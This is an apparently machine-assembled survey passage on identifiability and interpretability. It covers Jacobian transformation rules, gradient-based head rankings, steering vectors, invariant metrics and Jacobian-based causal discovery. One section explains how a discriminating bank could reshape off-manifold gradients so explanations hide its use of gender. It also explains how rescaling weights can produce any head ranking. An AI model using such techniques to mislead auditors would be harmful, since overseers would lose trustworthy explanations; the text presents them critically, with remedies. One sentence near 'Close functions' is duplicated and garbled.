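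The assumption about cancellation excludes some simple mixtures. If the recordings are x₁ = 2s₁ + 3s₂ and x₂ = s₂, the combination (3s₁ − 2s₂)/√13 has no effect on x₁ when the perpendicular combination is held fixed. The rotated Jacobian has three nonzero entries, as the original does, so counting them can't distinguish the rotated sources from the true ones (own calculation). Nonlinearity helps because the derivatives vary from point to point, so a fixed rotation can't cancel them everywhere. In Zheng and colleagues' simulations, recovery passed 0.9 once the nonlinear part of the mixture had a weight of about 10%.

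In practice, DSReg estimates the derivatives of the observations with respect to the encodings by fitting a small linear regression around each of a number of sample points. It then searches for the rotation R that minimises

(1/m) Σₐ ‖BₐRᵀ‖₁

where Bₐ is the estimated Jacobian at point a, m is the number of points, and the double bars stand for the sum of the absolute values of the entries. This sum is easier to minimise than a count of nonzero entries, but the theorem covers only the count. Even with exact Jacobians, one test gave an average recovery score of 0.90 instead of 1, because the sum sometimes favours a slightly mixed rotation.

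The table gives results for encoders trained on images. The scores are average absolute correlations between matched true and learned components. The last column shows how well a linear map from all the encodings predicts the true components. Rotating the encodings does not change this measure.

| Images | Score before DSReg | Score after DSReg | Linear fit (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight coloured regions of varying intensity | 0.625 | 0.958 | 0.918 |
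| Eight moving objects | 0.591 | 0.961 | 0.924 |
| 3DShapes, six factors | 0.640 | 0.921 | 0.861 |

The information was present before the rotation but spread across coordinates. Methods that use only the encodings, including linear ICA, left the components nearly as mixed as before. When two components had identical footprints, DSReg recovered them jointly but couldn't separate them, as the theory predicts.

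Any failure in the linear stage carries through to the method's final result. On dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes, the linear fit was only about 0.53 and DSReg scored about 0.60. Zheng and colleagues had already limited the shapes' rotation to a quarter turn, because a symmetrical shape looks the same at several angles and the image doesn't determine its full orientation.

All these tests used simulated or rendered data, mostly with Gaussian components by design. Like structural sparsity, DSReg depends on the choice of observations. Zheng and colleagues report that the method fails after a dense random projection of the observations, because every projected value then depends on many components.

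### When models match only approximately

Two trained language models never assign exactly the same probabilities, and nearly equal probabilities don't generally imply that their hidden vectors are nearly linearly related. According to Nelson and colleagues, Nielsen and colleagues (2025) showed that a small Kullback–Leibler divergence between two models' next-token distributions doesn't guarantee similar representations in the last hidden layer. This divergence is the average log-ratio between the probabilities that the two models assign, and cross-entropy training minimises a model's divergence from the data distribution. Nielsen and colleagues also constructed a different distance between models that does guarantee similar representations when it is small.

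Two models can have very similar output distributions even when no linear map relates their hidden vectors, as an example with a rare label shows (own calculation). Suppose model a always gives label 2 a probability of one in a million. Model b does the same for half of the inputs but gives one in a billion for the other half, and the models otherwise agree closely. The average divergence is only about 0.000003. But with the output vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the second entry of b's hidden vector differs by about 6.9 between the two halves, while a's barely changes. If the split is unrelated to a's first entry, no linear map can turn a's hidden vectors into b's. The divergence stays small because it gives little weight to rare labels, while the hidden vectors depend on log-ratios of probabilities, which can change a lot even when the probabilities are tiny.

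The Gaussian setting of Klindt and colleagues is more forgiving. Let δ be the amount by which the alignment loss exceeds its minimum, and ε the distance between the covariance matrix of the encodings and the identity. Then some orthogonal matrix Q satisfies

E|y − Qs|² ≤ D + (ε + D)², with D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ))

With ρ = 0.9, δ = 0.018 and ε = 0, the squared error is at most 0.11. With ρ = 0.99 and the same δ, the bound rises to about 1.7, which is nearly useless for two components with a total variance of 2 (own calculation). Under this bound, slowly changing worlds require more precise training. But recovery in the simulations was best at high ρ, so training may also come closer to the minimum there.

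### What is known about earlier layers

Each of these guarantees concerns one layer. For softmax models it is the vector that the output vectors multiply, and for LeJEPA it is the encoding to which the training loss applies. Interpretability researchers often study middle layers, where the same arguments don't work.

Later layers can undo a nonlinear change made by earlier ones. If we apply an invertible nonlinear map to the activations of a middle layer and apply its inverse at the start of the next layer, the network's outputs stay the same, but no linear map relates the old activations to the new ones. A particular architecture may be unable to represent these maps, but matching outputs alone don't rule them out.

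Nelson and colleagues get around this by restricting the later layers. They assume that two training runs produce the same outputs, and that the later layers never stretch or shrink small distances by more than a factor of 1 + L. The middle-layer activations of the two runs then agree up to a rotation, reflection and shift, with an error of at most

c √(2L + L²) Δ

where c and Δ don't depend on the model. We can translate one run's activations into the other's by going forward through the later layers of one network and backward through those of the other. If both steps nearly preserve distances, so does the translation, which makes it nearly rigid.

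The bound grows quickly when L is small. A distortion of 1% gives √(2L + L²) = 0.14, and 10% gives 0.46 (own calculation). Later layers that discard information don't satisfy the assumption for any L, because they map different activations to the same output. A good classifier does this when it gives two different photographs of cats the same probabilities (own inference). The theorem seems better suited to autoencoders, which must preserve enough information to reconstruct their inputs.

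Linear ICA may also remove the remaining rotation. Nelson and colleagues prove that if the activations from different runs nearly match up to a linear map, applying linear ICA to them makes them nearly match up to order and sign. This requires ICA to converge properly, but it doesn't require the data to have true independent components. To claim recovery as well, they need a similar distance-preserving assumption about the process that generated the data. They report near-matches in existing pretrained models. They also report that ICA separated biological variation from laboratory artefacts in a large model of cell images.

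Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of the language model GPT-2. They ran about 2,000 sentences through each model and measured how strongly the best linear combinations of one model's activations correlated with those of another. The last hidden layer agreed much more closely across models than three earlier layers did. This isn't a strict test of the theorem, since models of different sizes don't assign the same probabilities. It also doesn't show whether the earlier layers differ across models only by some simple nonlinear map or contain different information.

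Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that their condition on the later layers is difficult to test. The condition is closely related to the singular values of those layers' Jacobian, which measure how much the layers stretch small changes in different directions. If all the singular values are close to 1, the layers nearly preserve small distances. Several common regularisation techniques push these values towards 1, but that alone doesn't establish a useful value of L for any particular language model.

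## How much of a Jacobian is fixed

Two models that fit the data equally well can still differ by any transformation the assumptions don't rule out, such as a separate distortion of each component or one unknown linear map. The resulting difference between their derivatives follows from the chain rule.

### Changing coordinates changes derivatives

Let z be the estimated components in one model and z′ = h(z) the components in another, where h is smooth and has a smooth inverse. Let F be an output that the first model computes from its components, such as the score for one label. The second model computes the same output from z′, so its function is F′(z′) = F(h⁻¹(z′)). Differentiating this gives

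J_F′(z′) = J_F(z) J_h(z)⁻¹

The encoder's Jacobian changes from J_g to J_h J_g, because the components are the encoder's outputs rather than its inputs.

Even componentwise recovery leaves much of the Jacobian undetermined (own calculation). Suppose one laboratory recovers the loudness of two speakers, z₁ and z₂, and F = 3z₁ + 2z₂. The gradient is (3, 2) everywhere, so speaker one seems to matter more. A second laboratory recovers the same speakers but reports the first on a logarithmic scale, z₁′ = ln z₁, so its gradient is (3z₁, 2). The two gradients agree at z₁ = 1, but at z₁ = 0.5 the second is (1.5, 2), and speaker two seems to matter more. Both gradients are correct, because for speaker one the first laboratory measures the effect of adding a unit of loudness and the second measures the effect of a proportional increase.

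Componentwise freedom can therefore change the ranking of components by importance, but it preserves zeros, because the rule only divides each derivative by a nonzero number. It also preserves signs, up to one flip per component, because an invertible smooth function of one variable either rises everywhere or falls everywhere. Comparisons between outputs stay the same too. If speaker one raises one label's score twice as fast as another label's, the ratio is 2 in every equivalent model, because both derivatives are divided by the same number. For an encoder, the rule multiplies all the derivatives of one component by the same number, so at any given input the ranking of microphones by their influence on that component stays the same.

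If the components are identified only up to an invertible linear map, zeros in the Jacobian can become nonzero too. Suppose F = z₁, so the gradient is (1, 0), and the second model has z′ = Az, where A has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). Then A⁻¹ has rows (1, −1) and (0, 1), and the gradient with respect to z′ is (1, −1). The second component has the same value in both models, but the derivative with respect to it is 0 in one and −1 in the other. A partial derivative depends on what we hold fixed, and raising z₂ while holding z₁ + z₂ fixed means lowering z₁ by the same amount. A model can therefore recover a component perfectly and still give a misleading derivative with respect to it, because the other components are mixed.

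### What each grade preserves

The table applies the rule to the grades of identifiability from the first section, plus the rotations and reflections that some training objectives leave undetermined (own derivation). The entries describe the derivatives of an output with respect to the components.

| Remaining freedom | Zero pattern | Sign | Magnitude | Rank | Gradient times a small displacement |
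|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order and scale | Survives, up to order | Survives, up to one flip per component | Changes by a constant factor per component | Survives | Survives for each component |
| Componentwise | Survives, up to order | Survives, up to one flip per component | Changes by a factor that varies from point to point | Survives | Survives for each component |
| Rotation or reflection | Lost | Lost | Entries change, but the gradient keeps its length | Survives | Only the total survives |
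| One invertible linear map | Lost | Lost | Lost | Survives | Only the total survives |
| Any smooth invertible map | Lost | Lost | Lost | Survives | Only the total survives |

The rank of a Jacobian is the number of independent directions in which small changes to the components can move the outputs. Multiplying the Jacobian by an invertible matrix doesn't change its rank, so if a single output's gradient is zero in one model, it is zero in every equivalent model. The same argument applies to a group of components when equivalent models differ only by mixing components within the group, as with two voices that reach exactly the same microphones. Whether an output responds to the group is then the same in all of these models.

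The last column of the table follows from a cancellation. A small displacement δz in the first model becomes J_h δz in the second, so

J_F′ δz′ = J_F J_h⁻¹ J_h δz = J_F δz

A small change has the same effect on the output in both models, provided it is the same change in each, but the models may attribute that effect to the components differently. In the linear example, the displacement (1, 1) in the first model becomes (2, 1) in the second. The output changes by 1 in both, but the first model attributes 1 to the first component and 0 to the second, while the second model attributes 2 and −1.

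For larger displacements, the two laboratories' predictions no longer agree when h is nonlinear. If speaker one's loudness rises from 1 to 2, F rises by 3. The first laboratory predicts this exactly, but the second multiplies its starting derivative of 3 by ln 2 and predicts 2.08. Adding up many small steps along the same path gives 3 in both models.

If the models can differ only by a linear map, this problem doesn't arise, because the same matrix transforms displacements of any size. Comparisons between inputs are also preserved, so if the gradient is the same at two inputs in one model, it is the same at both in the other models. A nonlinear map's Jacobian generally varies from input to input, so gradients that are equal in one model can differ in another.

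### Rescaling weights without changing the function

A reparameterisation can change derivatives within a network without changing any prediction. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, studied how this affects rankings of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pass information between tokens. A head computes a query vector for one token and a key vector for another, and their dot product sets the strength of the connection between the two tokens. Doubling the weights that produce the queries and halving those that produce the keys leaves the dot product the same, but it halves the gradient of the training loss with respect to the query weights and doubles the gradient with respect to the key weights.

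Engineers often treat heads with large gradients as important. Suppose a head's score is the combined length of its two gradients, whose squared lengths are a and b. Rescaling the weights by a factor c changes the score to

S(c) = √(ac² + b/c²)

A head's score grows without limit as its scale c increases. Kim proves that if each head can be rescaled separately and both its gradients are nonzero, we can produce any ranking of the heads by choosing their scales. We go through the heads from lowest to highest in the desired ranking and increase each one's scale until its score exceeds the previous head's. For example (own calculation), if both gradients have length 1 in head one and length 2 in head two, the scores are 1.41 and 2.83. Setting c = 3 for head one raises its score to 3.02 and reverses the ranking.

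Kim tested this on trained networks by rescaling the heads, confirming that the predictions hadn't changed, and ranking the heads again. In 66 tests on individual layers of language classifiers, the median overlap between the top three heads before and after rescaling was one in three. The effect was largest when the ranking was used to choose which heads to remove. In one classifier that labels sentences as positive or negative, the two rankings differed on only four of the 22 heads to remove, but accuracy after removal was 50.92%, close to chance, with the original ranking and 94.84% with the ranking from the rescaled weights.

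That was the most extreme of 14 such tests, and Kim chose the scale factors. Ordinary networks are less uneven, since balancing the paired weights in eight public models required factors between 0.837 and 1.077. But mild rescaling also had effects, including an accuracy gap of almost 18 percentage points on another task. Some model compression methods routinely rescale weights this way, so someone who ranks heads after compression may be using scales chosen for an unrelated purpose.

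Several alternatives gave the same top three heads before and after rescaling in all 66 tests. One removes each head in turn and measures the effect on the output. Another multiplies the length of the gradient by the length of the weights, so the two scale factors cancel much as they do in the product of a gradient and a displacement. A third balances the weights before measuring. However, a ranking that stays the same after rescaling isn't necessarily useful. Kim notes that removing the heads selected both before and after rescaling can still damage accuracy.

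These results concern gradients with respect to weights. Derivatives with respect to the network's inputs don't change, because they depend only on the function the network computes. Rescaling queries and keys doesn't change the residual stream, the vector that a transformer updates at each layer, so derivatives with respect to that vector don't change either (own inference). These last derivatives do change if we rewrite the residual stream in new coordinates and adjust the surrounding weights to compensate.

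### What a steering vector's effect determines

Researchers can make a language model's answers more formal or polite by adding a vector to the activations at some layer. They often interpret this steering vector as the model's internal direction for that trait. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that the vector's effect on the output can't justify this interpretation.

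Their main argument is about a fixed network. To first order, adding αv to the activations changes the output scores by αJv, where J is the Jacobian of the later layers. If another vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have the same first-order effect. For instance, if the later layers use only the sum of two activations, adding (1, 0), (0, 1) or (5, −4) gives the same result. The vectors v₀ that satisfy Jv₀ = 0 form the null space of J, which contains nonzero vectors whenever the rank of J is smaller than the number of activations.

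The argument is sound at a single input, but it supports weaker conclusions about real models than the paper claims. A language model has more tokens than activations in a layer, so J could have full rank and no nonzero vectors in its null space. J also changes with the prompt, so a vector that has no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another. Two steering vectors are therefore equivalent in general only if their difference lies in the null space for every prompt (own inference).

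The experiments don't show that the null space is large, either. Venkatesh and Kurapath added random vectors perpendicular to the steering vector and found that classifiers gave the resulting text similar scores for traits such as formality. In their main test, with ten random vectors per trait, the average difference was between 0.06 and 0.19 standard deviations. But the model's output scores changed a lot. For formality in Llama-3.1-8B, the steering vector moved them by a distance of 119 and the perpendicular vector moved them by another 64. For truthfulness in Qwen2.5-3B, the perpendicular vector moved them by 118, slightly more than the steering vector's 113. A vector in the null space would have moved them by almost nothing. The experiments therefore show that many changes to the output have little effect on a formality score, which is a weaker claim than that the perpendicular vectors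 have little effect on the output.

The paper also reports that adding perpendicular vectors moved the scores 47% to 73% as much as replacing the steering vector with a random one of the same length. The comparison is uneven because replacing a vector with a nearly perpendicular one of equal length is a change 1.41 times as large as adding one. We would therefore expect about 71% even if perpendicular vectors had no special status (own calculation).

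An appendix uses the transformation rule to argue separately that a direction is meaningful only together with the coordinates of the activations. If we multiply the activations by an invertible matrix A and the next layer's weights by A⁻¹, the steering vector v becomes Av and has exactly the same effect. However, the first-order effect Jv is the same in all coordinates.

### Derivatives that predictions leave open

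The models compared so far compute the same outputs at every input. The data can leave derivatives undetermined in other ways, because training compares only the network's final probabilities with the data, and only at inputs that occur there.

A classifier computes its probabilities by applying softmax to scores called logits. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so we can add the same function of the input to all of them without changing the probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that this can change the gradient of a single logit arbitrarily. Suppose an image has two pixels, and the gradients are (2, 0) for the "cat" logit and (1, 0) for the "dog" logit. Adding 5x₂ − 2x₁ to both logits changes their gradients to (0, 5) and (−1, 5) (own calculation). The cat logit now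 seems to depend only on the second pixel, though the probabilities are the same as before for every image.

The difference between the two gradients is still (1, 0), so reading out one label's score relative to another's avoids the problem. Gradients of the probabilities or the loss avoid it too. In a language model, adding the same vector to every row of the unembedding matrix shifts all the logits by the same amount, so the same freedom exists if the architecture lets those rows vary independently (own inference).

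Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that logit gradients often highlight sensible parts of an image because the logits also define an implicit model of what images in each class look like. Under that model, a logit's gradient is the direction in which an image becomes more typical of that logit's class. When they trained networks so that the implicit model matched real images more closely, the gradients became more structured and scored better as explanations. Making the match worse had the opposite effect. Gradients that look like a cat may therefore reflect what cats look like rather than what the classifier uses to tell cats from dogs.

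A second freedom comes from the fact that real data occupy only a small part of the space of possible inputs. Most arrangements of pixels, for example, look like noise and never appear in a set of photographs. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) models the data as a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. If two classifiers agree everywhere on this surface, their derivatives along it must also agree, but their derivatives perpendicular to it can differ by any amount.

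They illustrate this with a bank that discriminates against women. Its classifier gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. The bank then adds each applicant's taxes as a third input, with a weight of zero. Taxes are always 40% of income, so the quantity 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every applicant, and the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing any decision:

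| | Gender | Income | Taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original gradient | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Gradient after the change | 0.9 | 400.1 | −1,000 |

Judging by the new gradient, gender hardly matters. The classifier discriminates exactly as before.

Anders and colleagues prove that a similar change exists for any smooth surface of this kind and almost any target explanation. If the surface has d dimensions and the space has D, the average squared difference between the new gradient and the target is at most d/D, after rescaling so that no derivative exceeds 0.5. They also retrained image classifiers to make their explanations look like the number 42. The explanations closely matched the target on new images, while accuracy changed by about 0.2%. The experiment shows that someone can deliberately manipulate explanations, but it doesn't measure how misleading gradients are after ordinary training. Still,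 ordinary training leaves the same freedom in the gradients, and Anders and colleagues suggest that this accounts for some of the noise in ordinary gradient maps.

The proposed remedy keeps only the part of the gradient that lies along the surface. In the bank example, both gradients then become about (0.9, 0.086, 0.034), and gender dominates again (own calculation). For images, the surface is unknown, so it has to be estimated from neighbouring examples or a trained autoencoder. On one set of small colour photographs, this took about 48 hours on four graphics processors.

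Hidden activations raise the same problem (own inference). Venkatesh and Kurapath found that the activations of Llama-3.1-8B on 200 prompts varied appreciably in only about 60 of 4,096 directions. They treat the remaining directions as part of the null space, but small variation in a direction doesn't mean the later layers ignore it. A more cautious reading is that these prompts rarely test how the later layers respond to changes in those directions. Two networks could therefore agree on all 200 prompts and still have very different derivatives there. The sample also exaggerates the effect, since 200 activations can vary around their average in at most 199 directions.

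### Close functions with distant derivatives

Trained networks usually agree only approximately, which creates a problem even at inputs that the data cover well. Suppose two functions differ by

sin(nx)/n

Accurate outputs don't guarantee accurate derivatives, however small the output error is. Suppose two functions differ by sin(nx)/n. They are never more than 1/n apart, which is 0.001 when n = 1,000, but their derivatives differ by cos(nx), which still reaches 1. If they differ by sin(n²x)/n instead, the functions get closer as n grows, while the largest difference between their derivatives grows to n.

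Limiting the second derivative of the difference between the functions solves the problem. If that second derivative is at most M in absolute value and the functions differ by at most ε, then their first derivatives differ by at most √(2εM) at inputs far enough from the edge of the range (own derivation). With ε = 0.001 and M = 1, this is about 0.045. In the sine example, ε is 1/n and M is n, so the bound stays at 1.41 however small ε becomes.

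A researcher can also measure the effect of a larger step. If two models agree to within ε at both ends of a step of length t, their average slopes over that step differ by at most 2ε/t, however the functions behave in between. With ε = 0.001 and a step of 0.5, the difference is at most 0.004. The effects of larger interventions are therefore more reproducible across models than exact derivatives, provided the step stays within the region where the models agree.

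### The derivative as a fact about one network

Someone who studies a single trained network could reply that none of this matters, because the network has particular weights and its derivatives are facts about it. If the Jacobian indicates that a small change to one activation will raise a token's score, that prediction is correct whether or not another network would have fitted the data equally well.

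The reply is right about claims of this kind. Even the bank's second gradient accurately describes its classifier. If an applicant reported taxes that didn't match their income, the score would change enormously, and a gradient is a good way to discover this. An engineer who wants to know how a network would respond to strange or malicious inputs needs the derivatives that point away from ordinary data, and removing them would hide that response.

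The gradient doesn't support a broader conclusion such as "The bank's decisions depend mainly on taxes," which is a claim about real applicants. "The second speaker has no effect on this output" is a claim about the voices behind the data, so it requires at least componentwise recovery of the true components. If they are recovered only up to a linear transformation, a zero in the Jacobian can become any other number.

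Claims about what the network represents are harder to classify. For example, a claim that one head matters more than another depends on the choice of units if it is based on gradient scores. The scores are fixed for given weights, but they compare a unit change in one head's weights with a unit change in another's. Rescaling changes these units without affecting what the network does, and even the exact weights don't determine which units to use. Removing each head and measuring the change in the output avoids this problem because it measures both effects on the same scale. The result still describes only this network, and another training run might distribute the computation differently across heads.

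### Restoring invariance with a declared metric

To compare the sizes of derivatives, we need a metric, a rule that assigns a length to every small displacement and so determines which changes count as equally large. Interpretability tools often implicitly use the Euclidean length of the activation vector, which depends on the coordinates. If we state the metric explicitly and transform it along with the coordinates, comparisons give the same result in every coordinate system.

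Suppose the squared length of a displacement δ is δᵀGδ, where G is a positive definite matrix. When the activations are multiplied by A, the same rule in the new coordinates has the matrix

G′ = A⁻ᵀ G A⁻¹

where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of A⁻¹. If q is the gradient of an output, written as a column, the largest first-order change from a displacement of length 1 is √(qᵀG⁻¹q), and this is the same in both sets of coordinates. So is the displacement that produces it, apart from the conversion by A.

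The earlier linear example shows the difference (own calculation). If G is the identity in the first model, the gradient (1, 0) has length 1. In the second model, the gradient is (1, −1). Its length is 1.41 if we use the identity again, but it remains 1 if we convert the metric to G′, whose inverse has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). The choice also affects the direction of the push. Using the identity again gives a push along (2, −1) in the first model's coordinates, instead of (1, 0).

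Invariance doesn't tell us which metric to declare. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, uses one based on the model's own predictions. A displacement counts as long if it changes the next-token probabilities a lot:

KL(p ‖ p_δ) ≈ ½ δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀHJ

Here p and p_δ are the probabilities before and after the displacement, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. J is the Jacobian from the chosen layer to the final hidden vector, and H is the covariance of the rows of the unembedding matrix, weighted by the token probabilities. Adding the same vector to every row doesn't change H, so this metric also removes the common shift in the logits (own inference).

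Some displacements barely affect the predictions, so G may have no usable inverse. Picozzi replaces it with G + αR, where R is a reference metric and α is a small positive number. The invariance then holds only if R is also converted to the new coordinates. Picozzi tested this on a language model with 410 million parameters by rewriting the final activations in a range of new coordinates and computing the most efficient direction for a given change in behaviour. When R was converted too, the relative error was at most 7.4 × 10⁻¹³. When R was reset to the identity in the new coordinates, the median relative error was 1.23, which means the error was typically larger than the correct answer.

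The experiments that use the model's original coordinates set R to the identity, so their results are invariant only relative to a choice that came from those coordinates. This choice matters most for directions that hardly affect the predictions, where αR outweighs G. A change of coordinates preserves the number of positive eigenvalues of G but not their sizes, so caution is needed in treating those sizes as the strengths of the model's most important directions. Eigenvalues measured relative to R stay the same if R is also converted to the new coordinates (own inference).

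The metric measures effects on the output accurately. Across 99 combinations of model, layer and prompt, the ratio of the actual change in predictions to the predicted change had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. Picozzi also switched off individual features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into a sum of many simpler parts. Across 303 such interventions, the metric's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the actual effects, compared with 0.896 for the strength of the feature's activation. This is good evidence that the approximation holds at these sizes, but Picozzi acknowledges that it doesn't establish what any feature represents.

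The metric contains the Jacobian J, so it also has the problems of derivatives away from the data. Two networks can make the same predictions on all ordinary text while their metrics give different lengths for a displacement that ordinary text never produces (own inference).

A metric based on the spread of the data avoids part of this problem (own derivation). Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations, and measure the size of a gradient q by √(qᵀΣq), the standard deviation of the output change that q predicts across the data. Two laboratories whose activations differ by a linear map get the same number without agreeing on a reference, because each calculates Σ from its own activations. Directions in which the data don't vary contribute nothing, so the bank's two gradients, which give every real applicant the same score, get the same value. If the data lie on a curved surface, a single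 covariance matrix for all the data is only an approximation.

Componentwise freedom needs a different convention, because the distortion of a component can vary from point to point. We can measure each component in percentiles by dividing the derivative with respect to it by its probability density (own derivation). For the two speakers with F = 3z₁ + 2z₂, suppose the first loudness is spread evenly between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 5. Raising the loudness by one percentile then increases F by 0.06 for speaker one and by 0.10 for speaker two. A laboratory that records loudness on a logarithmic scale finds the same two numbers, so the ranking of the speakers no longer depends on the scale, though it still depends on the choice to compare percentiles and on how loudly these two people happened to speak.

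The percentile method works only because each component already belongs to one speaker. If the components are mixed, a metric can give the gradients (1, 0) and (1, −1) the same length, but we can't use it to determine which gradient describes the separate voices.

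## Jacobian readouts built on identifiable models

A metric can't separate mixed components, so some researchers first train a model covered by a recovery theorem and then differentiate it. They have used such readouts to work out which measured variables cause which, which neurons carry a hidden variable, and which patterns a physical system has stored.

### Reading a causal graph from the encoder

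Reizinger, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Jacobian-based Causal Discovery with Nonlinear ICA*, look for which measured variables cause which others. For example, altitude affects temperature and not the reverse. In their model, each variable xᵢ is a function of its direct causes and its own noise term sᵢ, which stands for everything else that affects it. The noise terms are independent, and the arrows from causes to effects form a graph without loops. Substituting the equations for the causes into one another gives a mixing function x = f(s), whose latent components are the noise terms.

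Their simplest example is a chain in which x₁ affects x₂ and x₂ affects x₃:

x₁ = s₁

x₂ = ax₁ + s₂

x₃ = bx₂ + s₃

The Jacobian of the mixing function has rows (1, 0, 0), (a, 1, 0) and (ab, b, 1). The entry ab appears because s₁ affects x₃ through x₂. The encoder's Jacobian has rows (1, 0, 0), (−a, 1, 0) and (0, −b, 1). Its last row starts with a zero because x₁ does not appear in s₃ = x₃ − bx₂. The nonzero off-diagonal entries of the encoder's Jacobian therefore mark only direct causes.

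The same is true of nonlinear systems. Let A contain the derivative of each variable with respect to its direct causes, and let the diagonal matrix B contain its derivative with respect to its own noise. The chain rule gives J_f = A J_f + B, so the encoder's Jacobian is

J_f⁻¹ = B⁻¹(I − A)

Multiplying by B⁻¹ only rescales the rows, so the off-diagonal zeros are exactly those of A.

A nonlinear chain shows why componentwise recovery is enough (own calculation). Suppose x₂ = x₁² + s₂ and x₃ = 3x₂ + s₃. At x₁ = 1, the true encoder's Jacobian has rows (1, 0, 0), (−2, 1, 0) and (0, −3, 1). A trained encoder might return the components in another order and on other scales, with rows (0, −6, 2), (5, 0, 0) and (2, −1, 0). Rescaling doesn't change which entries are zero, so only the order has to be worked out. Every variable depends on its own noise, so its row must have a nonzero entry in that variable's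 column. The row (5, 0, 0) can only belong to x₁, which leaves (2, −1, 0) for x₂ and (0, −6, 2) for x₃. Reizinger and colleagues prove that we can always resolve the order if the graph has no loops.

We can also recover the strengths of the direct effects (own derivation). Dividing a row by the entry for its own variable cancels the unknown scale, and reversing the sign then gives the effects. The row (2, −1, 0) correctly gives 2 as the rate at which x₂ rises with x₁, and (0, −6, 2) correctly gives 3 as the rate at which x₃ rises with x₂.

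Recovering the sources only up to a linear transformation would not be enough. If the third output were s₂ + s₃, its Jacobian row would be (−2, −2, 1), and x₁ would wrongly appear to be a direct cause of x₃.

The guarantee also assumes faithfulness, which means that a derivative doesn't vanish where an arrow exists. In the nonlinear chain, the derivative of s₂ with respect to x₁ is −2x₁, so the arrow disappears at x₁ = 0. If x₁ is symmetric around zero, averaging the derivative over many points doesn't recover the arrow, because positive and negative values cancel, but averaging the absolute values does (own calculation). The theorem also assumes that no hidden variable affects two measured ones and that the same graph applies to every data point. Reizinger and colleagues point out that physical objects can violate this last assumption, for instance if they affect one another only while touching.

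They used contrastive learning on pairs of related observations to recover the noise terms. The table shows their results on simulated nonlinear systems with a known causal order. The recovery score is the average correlation between true and estimated noise terms, and accuracy is the share of matrix entries correctly classified as zero or nonzero. The alternative method used the same encoder but tested whether each variable was statistically independent of each noise term.

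| Variables | Recovery score | Accuracy from the Jacobian | Accuracy from independence tests | Accuracy if every entry counts as nonzero (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Accuracy was poor with ten variables, despite a recovery score of 0.96. A little leftover mixing barely lowers a correlation, but it puts small numbers where the Jacobian should have zeros (own inference). Reizinger and colleagues limit this problem by setting the smallest entries to zero, but they acknowledge that this may require knowing how many arrows the graph has.

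The method did worse on sparse graphs, in which each possible arrow had a 0.25 probability of existing. With ten variables and nonlinear effects, its accuracy was 0.62, compared with 0.69 for the independence tests. Guessing that there are no arrows would score about 0.89 (own calculation, assuming accuracy counts every entry of the matrix).

Most of the experiments also used the true noise terms to put the rows in order. When a separate training step was used instead, it settled on an order in every run with three variables but in only 28% of the nonlinear runs with ten. Another test mixed six variables through networks of increasing depth. Recovery dropped from 0.98 to 0.60 and accuracy from 0.92 to 0.71 when the depth increased from four layers to five.

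Identifying a causal graph doesn't require componentwise recovery. Montagna (2025) observes in *On the identifiability of causal graphs with multiple environments* that the zeros of the Jacobian at one faithful point determine the graph, whereas ICA must recover the components everywhere. If the noise is Gaussian, data from two additional environments can be enough for any number of variables, provided the environments share causal mechanisms and rescale the noise terms in sufficiently different ways. The general contrastive theorem described earlier requires 21 values of the auxiliary variable for ten components.

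Montagna's proof looks at a single point, where the noise terms equal their means. Let T be the Jacobian there of the map from the true noise terms to those of a rival model. For each additional environment k, let Ωₖ be the diagonal matrix of changes in the second derivatives of the noise terms' log-density, and let Ω̂ₖ be the rival's version. If both models fit the data, then

TᵀΩ̂₁T = Ω₁ and TᵀΩ̂₂T = Ω₂

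and combining the two equations gives

T⁻¹(Ω̂₁⁻¹Ω̂₂)T = Ω₁⁻¹Ω₂

So T turns one diagonal matrix into another. If the diagonal entries are all different, T can only reorder and rescale the noise terms, and the two models have the same graph. Otherwise, T may mix the noise terms.

### Finding the neurons that carry a latent variable

Neuroscientists often want to know which recorded neurons respond to a hidden variable. *Time-series attribution maps with regularized contrastive learning* (Schneider, González Laiz et al., 2025) introduces xCEBRA, a method for questions like this. It trains an encoder on time-series data, then inverts the encoder's Jacobian to get a readout called the Inverted Neuron Gradient.

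The method extends CEBRA, which *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioral and neural analysis* (2022) describes as a form of nonlinear ICA based on contrastive learning. CEBRA takes neural activity as input and uses time, behavioural labels or both to select related pairs of observations.

An example with two latent variables and three neurons shows why the inversion is necessary (own calculation):

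x₁ = s₁

x₂ = s₁ + s₂

x₃ = s₂

We want the Jacobian of the mixing function, whose rows (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) show which latents each neuron responds to. One encoder that recovers both latents exactly has a Jacobian with rows (0.67, 0.33, −0.33) and (−0.33, 0.33, 0.67). In the first row, which is for s₁, neurons two and three have derivatives of equal size, although neuron three doesn't respond to s₁. The encoder uses neuron three to cancel the s₂ in neuron two.

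A matrix with two rows and three columns has no ordinary inverse, so we use the pseudoinverse, which for a matrix J with linearly independent rows is Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹. The pseudoinverse of this encoder's Jacobian has rows (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), which is exactly the map we wanted.

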